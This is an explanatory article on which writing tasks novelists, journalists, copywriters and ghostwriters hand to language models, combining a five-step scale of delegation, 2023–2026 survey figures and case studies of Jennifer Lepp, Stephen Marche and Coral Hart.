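# Which writing tasks professional writers and publishers delegate to language models

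## What does it mean to delegate part of a text to a language model?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or replies to whatever a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Novelists, journalists, copywriters, ghostwriters and publishing houses now use these programs for tasks ranging from listing character names to writing whole chapters.

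A writer delegates when she lets the model produce work that she then accepts, edits or rejects. She usually delegates a subtask, meaning one separable part of writing, such as finding a title, outlining, describing a place or writing dialogue. A common account holds that writers delegate description and keep dialogue and structure for themselves. Testing this account requires distinguishing between asking the model for options and using its finished text. A writer delegates description both when she asks for ten ways to describe rain and when she pastes in a finished page about rain that the model wrote.

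### How a model turns a prompt into text

A prompt consists of the instruction and material that a writer gives the model. The program breaks the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of "Mary had a little", where the likely next word is "lamb". Always choosing the likeliest word can make prose formulaic, so developers make the choice partly random. As a result, the same prompt usually produces a different paragraph each time, and writing tools often offer several versions at once. A model trained only to continue text does not reliably follow instructions, so developers have to train it further before "rewrite this in the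 first person" produces a rewrite.

A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one word at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of a small Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had selected "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of that word, the line ended in "habit" instead.

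For a writer, the more practical matter is how much of the manuscript the model receives. Its training data does not include her unfinished novel, so it can use only the text in its context window, which Anthropic's technical documentation, *Context windows*, compares to working memory. The window must hold the prompt, the conversation so far and the reply. When Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, had creative-writing students compose stories with GPT-3.5, the window held 4,096 tokens, and the researchers advised the students to stop at about 2,000 words. Anthropic's current models take a million tokens. The 150 public-domain novels that Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) collected in *Attention Flows* average about 147,000 tokens, and the longest runs to 488,000, so any of them would fit.

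A model may not use a whole book well even if it fits in the context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, and when Hicke and colleagues had nine models summarise the novels, the summaries dwelt more on the endings than human summaries did. The choice of text matters as well as the amount. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), working at the fiction company PocketFM, asked a single model 272 questions about five long serial novels and varied only the material supplied with each question. The model answered none correctly with no text, 18% with passages retrieved by a standard search, and 89% with evidence from the company's structured record of the story. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers deliberately chose most of the questions so that no single passage could answer them. On public-domain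 books, the model answered 31% correctly with retrieved passages and 63% with a structured record.

A model can also contradict itself in a story it is writing. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automated checker to count contradictions in facts, timelines and characters. The best model produced about one contradiction in every eleven stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one in every three. Most models did worst when given only a minimal plot. Newer systems stay consistent over greater lengths. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) kept a running record of the story's state and saw no noticeable decline in consistency or quality between 10,000 and 100,000 words.

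### Planning, putting into words, reviewing

Researchers who study writers and language models often borrow their categories from Linda Flower and John R. Hayes, who around 1980 asked people to think aloud while they wrote. Flower and Hayes described three activities: planning (setting goals, generating ideas and organising them), translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing (evaluating and revising what is already written). Writers move back and forth among the three.

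Most subtasks clearly belong to planning, translating or reviewing. Planning includes background research, character names, plot twists and outlines. Translating includes drafting a scene, describing a room, writing dialogue and continuing a stalled paragraph. Reviewing includes criticism, fact-checking, continuity checks and proofreading. Chakrabarty and colleagues built their experiment on this model and recorded what 17 students on Master of Fine Arts programmes asked for while writing 30 stories. One asked for a twist ending (planning), another asked for a first paragraph to be rewritten in Tolstoy's style (translating), and a third asked whether the story would work better in the first person (reviewing). Requests for wording were the most common, and a fairly large share of requests were for feedback.

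The boundaries between these categories are unclear, though. Three of the researchers labelled every request independently, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They labelled a request for a scene between two characters as translating, but a request for an exchange between two others as planning. Rewriting is also hard to classify, since Flower and Hayes put revision under reviewing while the 2023 study mostly counted it as translating. Any survey percentage for "planning" or "drafting" therefore deserves some suspicion.

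Hayes (2012) later gave up the three-part division in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. He added motivation, which the early model had left out, and stopped treating planning and revising as separate processes. He reasoned that a written plan is already a small text, for which the author has to find ideas, judge them and put them into words, and that the same is true of a revision. On this view, a novelist who asks a language model for an outline is delegating a short piece of writing that will guide a longer one, rather than a planning stage separate from writing.

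### A scale of delegation

The name of a subtask leaves open how much of it the writer gave away. Five steps, from least to most, cover the common cases:

1. Asking for options: the model lists possibilities, and the writer picks one or none.
2. Asking for criticism: the model comments on text that the writer has written.
3. Having one's own text rewritten: the writer supplies the sentences, and the model returns altered ones.
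4. Having a passage drafted for editing: the writer supplies instructions, and the model returns prose that she then reworks.
5. Publishing a draft almost unchanged.

The tasks in this list can lead to either AI-assisted or AI-generated text. Text is AI-assisted when a person wrote the wording and used a model for ideas, research, criticism or correction. It is AI-generated when the model produced the wording, even if a person edited it afterwards. Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, makes the same distinction in its rules. Options and criticism lead to AI-assisted text, and both kinds of drafting lead to AI-generated text. Rewriting can lead to either. The text is AI-assisted if the model only fixes the commas and AI-generated if it recasts the paragraph, but nobody has a good rule for cases in between.

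The scale ranks cases by how much of the model's wording reaches the reader, not by their importance to the book. A twist ending that a novelist picked from a model's list may be what readers remember, even though none of the model's wording appears in her sentences. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) describes an experiment that separated ideas from wording. One group could use ChatGPT only for ideas, another only for sentences, a third for both and a fourth for neither. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale is enough. His own scale runs from fully human text, through completions and increasingly detailed prompts, to an automated pipeline, and he records separately how carefully a person reviewed the result. He is right that a generated text can be thoroughly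 checked. A single rough scale is still easier to use for comparing what different professions delegate, as long as readers don't take a low position on it to mean a small contribution.

### One scene at each step

In an invented scene from a family novel, Ruth drives to her late father's house to tell her brother Daniel that she has sold it. Eight chapters of the novel are finished.

*Options.* The writer types a three-sentence summary and asks for ten ways Daniel might find out before Ruth tells him. The model returns ten one-line ideas, including an estate agent's card in the fruit bowl and a neighbour who congratulates him. The writer chooses the card idea and writes the scene herself.

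A writer who delegates criticism pastes in her own finished scene of 1,100 words and asks the model where it drags. The model returns a few paragraphs identifying two problems: Ruth explains her reasons twice, and Daniel finds the card so early that the conversation over tea has no secret left in it. The writer moves the card to the end but keeps both explanations because repeating herself is part of Ruth's character.

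To delegate rewriting, she selects one flat sentence, "The kitchen was cold and had a funny smell," and asks the model for something closer to Ruth's irritable way of talking. The model returns "The kitchen was cold, naturally, and something under the sink had died or was considering it," and she keeps the first half.

*Drafting for editing.* This time she has not written the scene. She gives the model the eight chapters, notes on the brother and sister, the point of view, the tense, and five events in order, ending with Daniel leaving without his coat. The model returns 1,200 words. She keeps the quarrel about the piano, cuts a closing paragraph in which Ruth reflects on grief, and rewrites most of Daniel's lines because the draft makes him far more articulate than he was in chapter two.

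*Publishing almost unchanged.* She supplies the same material and gets the same 1,200 words. She corrects a street name and goes on to the next scene.

In the last two cases the prompt and the reply are identical. The cases differ only in what the writer does next, and she may well do that in a word processor, outside any chat record. Writers vary greatly in how much of a draft they change. The software in the 2023 experiment produced a full first draft from each student's plot, and in 15 of the 30 stories the student kept less than 35% of it. Those students were volunteers using a model that is now long obsolete, so the figure can't be applied to current habits, but it does show that a request for a draft is weak evidence of what the finished text contains.

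### Chatbots, editing software and fiction tools

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will attempt any of the five steps, but the writer has to phrase the request and decide which parts of the manuscript to supply. Editing software, from the spellchecker to Grammarly, mostly corrects or rewrites existing text, although several programs now also draft on request.

Fiction tools have buttons for delegating particular subtasks to a model. The science fiction writers Amit Gupta and James Yu founded one such tool, Sudowrite, in 2020. *How Sudowrite Works*, which Capucho wrote for the company, lists its buttons, and they line up fairly well with the scale. Brainstorm offers names and plot points, and Describe offers sensory details for a selected moment. Chat answers questions such as whether the middle of the book sags. Rewrite and Expand alter the author's passages, while Write, Draft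 and First Draft produce new ones. No button corresponds to publishing the model's text unchanged, which remains the author's decision, but Sudowrite shows inserted model text in purple until the author edits it.

The Write button has two main modes, Auto and Guided. In Auto mode, the model continues the text from where it stops. In Guided mode, the user first types what should happen next, such as an explosion outside in the manual's example. Sudowrite's *Features* recommends Auto for authors who do not know what comes next and Guided for those who do. In Flower and Hayes's terms, a writer using Auto delegates both planning and wording, while a writer using Guided delegates mainly the wording.

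Capucho claims three advantages over ChatGPT: a model trained on fiction; a "Story Bible" that stores characters, setting and outline; and no need to learn how to phrase prompts. The first is hard to judge from a company's own marketing, and subscribers can also switch to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The second is more substantial, given what PocketFM's researchers found about well-chosen material. Sudowrite says its Write feature can use up to 20,000 words before the cursor and up to 20,000 more from linked chapters. That is well short of a typical novel, so the results depend heavily on how well the author has filled in the Story Bible.

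### What becomes cheap and what does not

Drafting used to take up much of a writer's paid time, but a model does it for almost nothing. In 2023, GPT-3.5 cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, so a 1,500-word draft cost less than a cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid each student $90 for up to three hours of turning such a draft into a story. Sudowrite's monthly plans now cost from $10 to $44.

Choosing and checking text still take time, even when generating it takes little. At its highest settings, one click on Write returns six versions of up to 2,000 words each, which would take up to 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Gupta told The Creative Penn, a podcast for authors, in 2021 that users should treat the output as a rough first draft, which implies that the remaining work is theirs. That work may also be less enjoyable. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that heavier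 use of autocomplete suggestions can raise quality and output while lowering writers' satisfaction with the process.

Some subtasks take much longer to check than others. A novelist can judge a list of twenty surnames in seconds, so she loses little if nineteen are bad. To judge a drafted chapter, she has to read all of it and compare it with the chapters before, and if it fails she has lost an hour. Based on checking time alone, one would expect writers to delegate the subtasks whose results they can check quickly, even where the model is mediocre, and to delegate long passages only when they trust the model or do not much mind how the passage turns out.

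## How many professional writers use language models, and for which tasks?

In 2025 surveys, between a third and three fifths of professional writers said they used AI in their work. The share was lowest among novelists with traditional publishers and highest among people who write for companies. These figures are self-reported by people who chose to answer, which is a bigger problem than usual because the subject makes so many writers angry.

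The most detailed figures come from the survey reported in *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025). Gotham Ghostwriters, an American ghostwriting agency, paid for it. In August and September 2025, the agency and more than a dozen partners, including the American Society of Journalists and Authors and the Professional Speechwriters Association, invited the writers in their networks to take part. Bernoff excluded anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week or claimed to do at least nineteen of twenty listed AI tasks every week, which left 1,481 complete responses. He analysed the 291 fiction authors separately because they earn their money differently, and he calls the other 1,190 respondents writing professionals.

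Bernoff asked how often people "use AI tools for writing, editing, or research". Of the writing professionals, 26% answered daily, 19% weekly, 16% sometimes, 17% rarely and 22% never. He counted everyone who answered "sometimes" or more often as a user, which gives 61%.

| Profession | Use AI daily | Use AI at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Thought leadership writers | 33% | 84% |
| PR and communications professionals | 30% | 73% |
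| Content marketing writers | 36% | 73% |
| Speechwriters | 30% | 70% |
| Book ghostwriters | 25% | 68% |
| Content editors | 19% | 61% |
| Copywriters | 23% | 60% |
| Nonfiction authors | 26% | 58% |
| Technical writers | 25% | 52% |
| Journalists | 18% | 44% |
| Fiction authors | 23% | 42% |
| Copy editors | 9% | 33% |

People in the top five professions all write mainly for a company or in a client's name. (Thought leadership writers produce articles that present an executive or a firm as an expert.) Copy editors come last, even though Grammarly and similar tools mainly correct text. One copy editor who rarely used AI told Bernoff that the tools had proved "unreliable, incomplete, and facile".

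Fiction authors are more divided than the rest. Almost half (49%) never use AI, and more than half of those who use it do so every day. 72% of fiction authors are at one extreme or the other, compared with 48% of the writing professionals.

### Titles, searches and rough drafts

Bernoff gave the AI users a list of twenty tasks. The percentages below show the share of AI users in each profession who used AI for a task at least sometimes.

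| Task | All professionals using AI | Content marketers | Nonfiction authors | Ghostwriters | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting titles or headings | 72% | 86% | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| Replacing web search | 71% | 68% | 82% | 77% | 69% |
| Brainstorming | 68% | 77% | 64% | 63% | 56% |
| Finding words or phrases | 68% | 71% | 75% | 57% | 54% |
| Other research | 63% | 59% | 77% | 66% | 65% |
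| Drafting text to edit further | 63% | 71% | 64% | 54% | 48% |
| Summarising documents | 60% | 64% | 66% | 49% | 52% |
| Outlining | 58% | 68% | 51% | 54% | 41% |
| Finding flaws and inconsistencies | 51% | 56% | 56% | 48% | 44% |
| Suggesting article or post ideas | 48% | 66% | 36% | 34% | 41% |
| Playing devil's advocate | 46% | 50% | 56% | 49% | 28% |
| Compiling long research reports | 42% | 35% | 59% | 43% | 33% |
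| Generating text to publish without significant editing | 7% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Titles, words and ideas rank high in the table, as they would if writers delegated only what they can check quickly. Drafts also rank high, even though they take longer to check. More AI users have a model draft text for them to edit than have it write outlines or look for flaws. Drafts may be less of an exception than they seem, because Bernoff's wording covers a single paragraph as well as a whole article, and "at least sometimes" counts an occasional experiment the same as a weekly habit.

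Web search also fits the idea poorly, because a writer can read an answer in seconds but needs longer to confirm it. Of the writing professionals, 91% were very or extremely concerned about factual errors in generated text. One copywriter told Bernoff that ChatGPT sometimes made up the conclusions of published studies and retracted them only when asked where the article stated them.

The tasks vary by profession. Content marketers mostly use AI to produce new material, and they lead the other three professions in using it for titles, ideas, outlines and drafts. Nonfiction authors tend to use it for research. Among ghostwriters who use AI, search is the only task that more than three quarters use it for, although some use it much more extensively. One uploads transcripts of more than ten hours of client interviews, gets help with an outline, and uses the model to match the client's voice.

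The journalists' column covers only about 50 people, since journalists made up about 10% of the sample and 44% of them used AI. With so few people, gaps of ten points mean little, and the 9% who publish generated text without significant editing are about five journalists.

### Seven per cent of whom?

The 7% in the bottom row is a share of AI users, though Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) gave it as a share of all respondents. The figure is easy to misread because Bernoff's own report mentions it in the same paragraph as the figures for all writing professionals. Since 61% of the professionals use AI, about 4% of the whole group publish generated text without significant editing. Fewer than 1% of AI users do so every day.

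The 63% of users who have a model draft text for editing amount to about 38% of all the professionals. By profession, the shares are about 52% of content marketers, 37% of ghostwriters, 37% of nonfiction authors and 21% of journalists. The table understates the differences between professions because it leaves out the many journalists who do not use AI.

The word "significant" is also open to interpretation, since a writer who cuts two sentences could honestly answer either way. Both the 38% and the 4% are therefore relevant to estimating how much generated wording reaches readers.

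Heavy users delegate more tasks, including drafting. Bernoff classed 15% of the professionals as advanced users, who use AI daily and do at least six different tasks with it each week. Of these, 90% have a model draft text for editing and 15% publish some generated text without significant editing. Among the lightest users, whom he calls dabblers, the shares are 43% and 3%. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since advanced users must do many tasks with AI, but drafting need not be one of them.

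Fiction authors who use AI average 4.5 tasks a week with it, compared with 3.6 for the other professionals. Among these authors, 82% use it to brainstorm, 73% to search and 71% to find words. No other task exceeds 66%, so at most about 28% of all the fiction authors in the sample use AI to draft text that they then edit. Eleven percent of the authors who use AI publish generated text without significant editing, which is about 5% of all the fiction authors, or some thirteen people.

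Bernoff's chart probably mislabels these as tasks that fiction authors do at least weekly. The bars add up to 9.2 tasks per person, about twice the stated weekly average of 4.5. They more likely count tasks done at least sometimes, which would make them directly comparable with the professionals' figures.

The list of tasks includes outlining but does not separate description from dialogue, so it cannot show whether novelists delegate description to language models and write dialogue themselves.

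### Novelists with and without a publishing house

Two other surveys from 2025 covered book authors, but they reached very different groups. BookBub, a company that promotes e-books to readers, surveyed the authors it works with and published the results in May 2025. Of the 1,229 who answered, 69% only self-publish, 6% have only published traditionally and 25% have done both. Most write popular fiction, including romance (59%) and fantasy, science fiction or horror (56%), and many write in both categories.

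About 45% of BookBub's authors were using generative AI for their work, 48% were not and did not plan to, and 7% were not but might. Of those using it, 60% did so frequently. Research was the most common purpose, at 81% of users, followed by marketing materials and then outlining or plotting. The high rank of plotting is some evidence against the common view that novelists work out structure themselves, but it doesn't refute it, because the figure combines authors who asked for options with authors who accepted a finished outline.

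Authors who told BookBub they use language models divided the work in very different ways. One used the model for plot twists, character names, scene descriptions and rewritten passages, and reviewed everything before accepting it. Another had the model write a first draft and then took over. A third discussed plot and character with the model but would never "hand over the writing of the work".

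For *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, Collett (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025. Of these, 90% publish through traditional houses. Two thirds (67%) never use AI, and the rest use it mostly for tasks they regard as non-creative, especially looking things up. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, around 20% use it for general facts and information, and around 8% use it to edit text written without AI.

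These percentages are shares of all the novelists, including those who don't use AI. Among those who do, about 60% use it for information and about a quarter for editing. Traditionally published novelists who use AI therefore have roughly the same most common use for it as BookBub's self-publishers. The two groups differ more in how many use AI at all.

Collett also found that novelists were more hostile to uses in which the model would supply more of the wording. 30% were "extremely negative" about using AI to find facts, compared with 43% for editing, 87% for writing short sections and 97% for writing whole novels. Many of the novelists consider editing deeply creative, so they don't all agree on which tasks are "non-creative". One novelist may ask a model to find repeated words and call this clerical work, while another would never use a model for it.

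The averages also don't reflect writers like Lizbeth Crawford, a novelist in several genres who appears in Collett's report. According to Sky News, she uses AI as a writing partner to spot plot holes and trim adjectives, and has gone from about one novel a year to three.

Of the authors in BookBub's survey who use generative AI, 74% do not disclose it to readers, which is about a third of all respondents. These authors did not necessarily use it to write their books. One saw nothing to disclose because the model only helped with social media posts, research and schedules. Others thought it was nobody's business and compared the model to a ghostwriter, whom an author doesn't name either. Bernoff found that 25% of advanced users wanted labels on content generated with the help of AI, compared with 91% of nonusers.

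### Growth since 2023

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed more than 1,700 authors in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Statista's *Ways book authors' are using artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States* reports that 23% used AI in their work. Of those users, 47% used it as a grammar tool, 29% used it to brainstorm plot ideas and characters, and fewer than 10% used it to generate text. That last group is at most about 2% of everyone surveyed.

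In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, received 787 responses to a survey. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* reports that 37% of the translators and 25% of the nonfiction writers had used AI to support their work. European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 8% of translators had used it because a publisher or other client asked them to.

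Repeated surveys are safer evidence of growth than the figures of 23% in 2023 and 42% or 45% in 2025, which come from surveys that reached different people and asked different questions. In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 74% of 573 copywriters used generative AI, up from 59% two years earlier. Use is lower among the American public but is also growing. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write*, the share who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who write with it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. By comparison, 45% of Bernoff's writing professionals used AI at least weekly in 2025.

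Bernoff and the agency have since launched a second round, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), and plan to publish the results early in 2027. The figures of 61% and 42% are more than a year old, and the copywriters' trend suggests they are now too low.

All of these surveys come from American or British organisations, but researchers elsewhere are asking similar questions. TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark, compared writing professionals with high-school students at the end of 2025. *Australian Authors’ Sentiment on Generative AI* covers 419 authors and illustrators, including their own use of generative AI at work. In France, a large survey of authors and artists was still collecting answers in November, when Sutton (2026) wrote about it in *IA génératives*.

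### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each surveyor counts as use. In Bernoff's survey, 26% of the writing professionals used language models daily, 45% at least weekly and 61% at least sometimes, while 78% had ever used them. The corresponding figures for fiction authors were 23%, 35%, 42% and 51%.

Collett's 33% counts every novelist who uses AI at all, so it should be compared with the 51% of Bernoff's fiction authors who do, rather than with his headline figure of 42%. The gap between the two groups is then 18 points, twice the 9-point gap between the headline figures.

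The surveys also covered different tools and purposes. Bernoff asked about research and editing as well as writing, and his respondents' tools include Grammarly and the transcription service Otter.ai. Half of the AI users in BookBub's survey use ProWritingAid, an editing program. Collett asked about the writing process, whereas BookBub asked about an author's work in general, including advertisements and newsletters. A novelist who uses ChatGPT only to shorten her blurbs therefore counts as a user in BookBub's survey but might well not in Collett's.

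Self-publishing matters so much partly because self-published authors have more tasks to delegate. They have to write the blurb, run the advertising and find a cover, or pay somebody to do it, while a publishing house does most of this for its authors. They also often have little money. One author in BookBub's sample would have liked to avoid AI for images and editing but could not yet afford to hire people. Genre may matter too. Romance and fantasy dominate the sample, but nearly all of its authors also self-publish, so the totals do not show how much of the difference is due to genre.

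The mix of professions has a similar effect on Bernoff's 61%. Content marketers were his largest group, at 18% of the professionals. A sample with more journalists and fewer marketers would have produced a lower figure even if every individual had behaved the same.

People with strong views about AI, whether enthusiasts or opponents, are probably more likely to answer these surveys. Bernoff recruited through newsletters and associations, and he says his three-point margin of error would apply only to a random sample. The Society of Authors invited 12,500 members and other authors, so its 787 responses represent at most about 6% of those invited. When Bernoff scored respondents by how heavily they used AI, the scores clustered at zero and around moderate use. This may reflect a real split in the profession, or it may partly reflect which writers were willing to fill in a fifteen-minute questionnaire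 about AI.

Some writers also have good reason to hide their use of language models. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through an AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text a model wrote. She produced eleven drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the suspicion remained. Her case is more recent than the surveys, but some novelists in Collett's study already worried that suspicions of AI use could damage their reputations. Published books are little help in identifying undisclosed use, because neither Amazon nor authors typically flag books written with AI, according to MIT IDE.

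Under-reporting probably varies by task. Few agents would drop an author for asking a chatbot to suggest titles, so the figures for titles and search are likely to be fairly accurate. Novelists have more reason to understate how often they use models for drafting, and above all how often they publish generated text unedited. In marketing, writers can instead face pressure to use AI. ProCopywriters found that a client, colleague or employer had required 35% of copywriters to use it.

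### Productivity, income and demand

Writers who use AI mostly believe that it helps them. Among Bernoff's AI-using professionals, 74% felt more productive and 2% less, and the average reported gain was 31%. On quality, 43% thought that their writing had improved, 49% saw no difference and 9% thought that it had got worse. Fiction authors who used AI were keener still: 87% reported higher productivity, by an average of 57%, and 60% reported better quality. (Some accounts inflate these results. Holloway, in *News Summary*, attributes a productivity figure of 92% and a quality figure of 59% to AI users in general, but both belong to the advanced users alone.)

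The 31% average gain in Bernoff's survey is based on writers' own reports. Nobody timed them or compared their texts. The average also leaves out most people for whom AI did not work, so it is best read as the gain reported by satisfied users. One of BookBub's authors tried AI a few times, found that it created more work, and stopped. Bernoff's survey would count someone like that as a nonuser and exclude them from the average.

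Advanced AI users earned a median of $120,100, 64% more than the nonusers' $73,400. This doesn't show that AI raised anyone's pay by that amount. Bernoff (2025), in *AI writer survey results; analyzing royalties; neuroscientific sneakers*, thinks it more likely that the highest-paid writers take up AI to become more productive.

Two details in his data support that reading. First, income does not rise steadily with use. Dabblers earned $101,200, slightly more than the $100,000 earned by basic users, who do three to five tasks a week with AI. Second, adoption is highest among people who write for executives and companies and lowest among journalists and copy editors, so part of the income gap may exist because the professions that use AI most pay better. Comparing the incomes of heavy users and nonusers in one profession, before and after the heavy users took up AI, would give much better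 evidence.

Bernoff also asked 806 freelancers and people at small agencies how AI had affected their business. Demand for their work had fallen for 45%, stayed the same for 49% and risen for 6%. Income had fallen for 40% and risen for 7%. Advanced users did better, but more of them still reported declines than gains. Demand had fallen for 35% of them and risen for 21%, and income had fallen for 31% and risen for 25%. Heavy use may help freelancers keep clients, or freelancers with plenty of clients may have more reason to use AI heavily.

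In Collett's survey, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. Some blamed competition from AI-generated books. Most authors also cannot live on novels alone, and Collett reports that the freelance copywriting and translation work many of them depend on is becoming scarce.

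## How do novelists who draft with a model divide the work?

Novelists who have explained how they work with a language model mostly come up with the premise and main characters themselves. They disagree far more about whether they or the model should write the first draft, and one changed her mind midway through a series.

### Jennifer Lepp's retreat from generated chapters

Jennifer Lepp, who took up self-publishing in 2016, writes cozy paranormal mysteries (light whodunits with magic in them) as Leanne Leeds for Amazon's Kindle, where some authors release a book a month. Josh Dzieza's report "The Great Fiction of AI" (The Verge, July 2022) brought her use of Sudowrite to a wide audience. Futurism's summary of that report, *Authors Are Starting to Use AI to Quickly Churn Out Novels*, puts her pace at one full-length novel every nine weeks. She allowed herself 49 days of that to write and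 edit, according to the MetaFilter discussion *Lepp allots herself precisely 49 days to write and self-edit a book* (2022).

Before she had a language model, when Lepp got stuck on a phrase such as "he looked", she ran a program that searched her e-books and showed her how other authors had put it. Sudowrite, which she began using in June 2021, gave her several versions at once. *How Kindle novelists are using ChatGPT* (Dzieza, December 2022) recounts that she first treated it as a kind of thesaurus, then tried putting some of its text into her books, and then let it lead the writing.

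Lepp soon stopped letting Sudowrite determine the direction of a draft. She told The Creative Penn in March 2023 that its Write button had "basically" generated the opening of one novel, somewhere between one and three chapters. She liked the text but not how she felt about it, and Dzieza called the experience alienating.

Bad prose does not seem to explain her retreat. The model did keep giving her characters swords, although her magical Florida had hardly any, as an extract from the Verge report that Longreads published notes. But her readers highlighted some of the model's sentences as particularly good, according to a line that a MetaFilter user apparently copied from the report. Their praise for single sentences doesn't show whether whole chapters would have been good enough for them.

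By 2023 she was drafting every scene herself in deliberately plain prose, which she calls "boring writing". Her example is "He looked at her, she looked at him, he blinked, she kissed him." During editing she pastes such passages into Sudowrite and has it expand them or suggest descriptive details. If two characters are arguing and the draft barely shows how they feel, she uses the Rewrite button to ask for facial expressions. She also uses it to fix passages where she has mixed up her tenses. For tangled sentences she prefers Quillbot, a paraphrasing program, with its creativity setting at its lowest so that it does not change her meaning.

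Lepp first had the model draft passages and later had it rewrite her own text. Her finished scenes still contain the model's wording, and she was unusually frank about this with Dzieza. Other authors in her private online groups would say they used ChatGPT for blurbs or plotting but never put its words in their books.

She uses the tool most in the early chapters, when the buildings and minor characters are new to her, and needs it less and less towards the end.

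Futurism reports that Sudowrite made Lepp faster but didn't enable her to write two novels at the same time. She had hoped the model could restart whichever one she had left a week earlier, but the plan "failed spectacularly". If she no longer knew where a story was going, the generated text did not help her reconnect with it.

### Who plots Lepp's murders?

Lepp also told Dzieza that AI did not drive her plots, but in the same interview she said that ChatGPT had generated the murder mysteries for books two to seven, some of which she then edited. In her prompt, she gave the setting (the small town of Table Rock, Texas) and the amateur sleuth, and asked for a victim, a cause of death, the killer, and four suspects, with the reasons each is suspected and later cleared.

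She attributed the apparent contradiction to the conventions of her genre. A cozy mystery needs an amusing murder, but she thinks the murder matters less than what the regular characters do around it. She invented those characters herself and has never asked a model to create one.

Three months later, she described a smaller role for ChatGPT to The Creative Penn. She said she always knew roughly who the victim and the killer would be, and used ChatGPT for extra suspects and red herrings. Her practice may have changed, or she may have described it differently to other authors. Either way, a novelist who says she keeps the plot may mean only the parts she cares about.

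Lepp refuses to delegate one task on ethical grounds: rewriting her own stories in the voice of the fantasy novelist Jim Butcher, whose deadpan tone she admires. She thinks that would be ripping him off. She had asked a model to rewrite a passage in his style and found the result convincing, and she could also use it to reproduce the styles of three independent authors who are friends of hers.

### Stephen Marche's novel in blocks

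The Canadian writer Stephen Marche let models write almost all the text of *Death of an Author* (2023), a short murder mystery. Wired published an extract under the title *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery*.

Marche worked in small pieces. He first reread detective writers such as Agatha Christie and Raymond Chandler, then had ChatGPT produce passages in their styles. In an example from Wired's review, *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, one prompt might ask for the author's death in the style of CBC news, and the next for the response of Augustus, a character in the book. Marche then put each passage into Sudowrite and reshaped it with buttons that shortened it, added detail or followed his own instructions. He told The Creative Penn (2023) that almost everything went through this process. He tried several other models and found only one comparable to Sudowrite,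 from the Canadian company Cohere.

The short blocks were partly necessary because models of that time had small context windows. Wired's reviewer observed that the software could not keep track of the details of plot and character. Marche would therefore have had to manage the structure himself and carry the story from one block to the next, whether or not he wanted to.

In Wired's extract, a professor who teaches crime and cyber fiction receives a handwritten invitation at his lakeside cottage after the death of the writer Peggy Firmin. The invitation "provoked disquiet and excitement in equal measure" as the boat that brought it left. The sentences are smooth and a little stock, which suits a pastiche of detective fiction better than it would most novels.

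The 95% figure counts words, so it doesn't reflect Marche's decisions about which styles to imitate, what each block should contain and which buttons to press on it. His method is also hard to place on the scale of delegation because he edited heavily but had a model carry out the edits, which left very little of his own wording in the text.

In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (The Atlantic, 2023), Marche complained that so little of the talk about AI came from experience using it. He and Lepp both used much weaker software than today's. A novelist who wants a current model to write at length no longer has to assemble the book from blocks of text.

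### Coral Hart's production line

Within two years, the South African romance writer who calls herself Coral Hart went from generating one paragraph at a time to drafting an entire book in one sequence. When she began writing with AI in early 2025, she usually needed two or three prompts for each paragraph. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, gives her total since February 2025 as 371 titles, or more than four a week. She had worked in publishing for 14 years, and she spent three months testing models and building a framework before it could produce a book.

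Hart described the process to AFP in this order:

1. She defines the concept, the style, the details of the characters and the chapter outlines.
2. Her system of models writes the full draft, which she says is generally not good.
3. A model gives the draft a "developmental edit", publishers' term for revising a book's structure and characters.
4. A further pass by a model corrects continuity and story problems, such as dropped plot threads, flat middles and people whose eyes have changed colour.
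5. A human proofreader removes remaining "AI tells", meaning phrases that give away a model's authorship, and does some rewriting.

Hart chooses a model to suit each subtask. She considers ChatGPT very good at dialogue but terrible at prose, and Claude good at story structure but terrible at sex drives. She uses Grok, which she calls "completely unhinged", for explicit scenes. She doesn't trust any of them to write a book from a bare instruction, because without her material they have nothing to work with.

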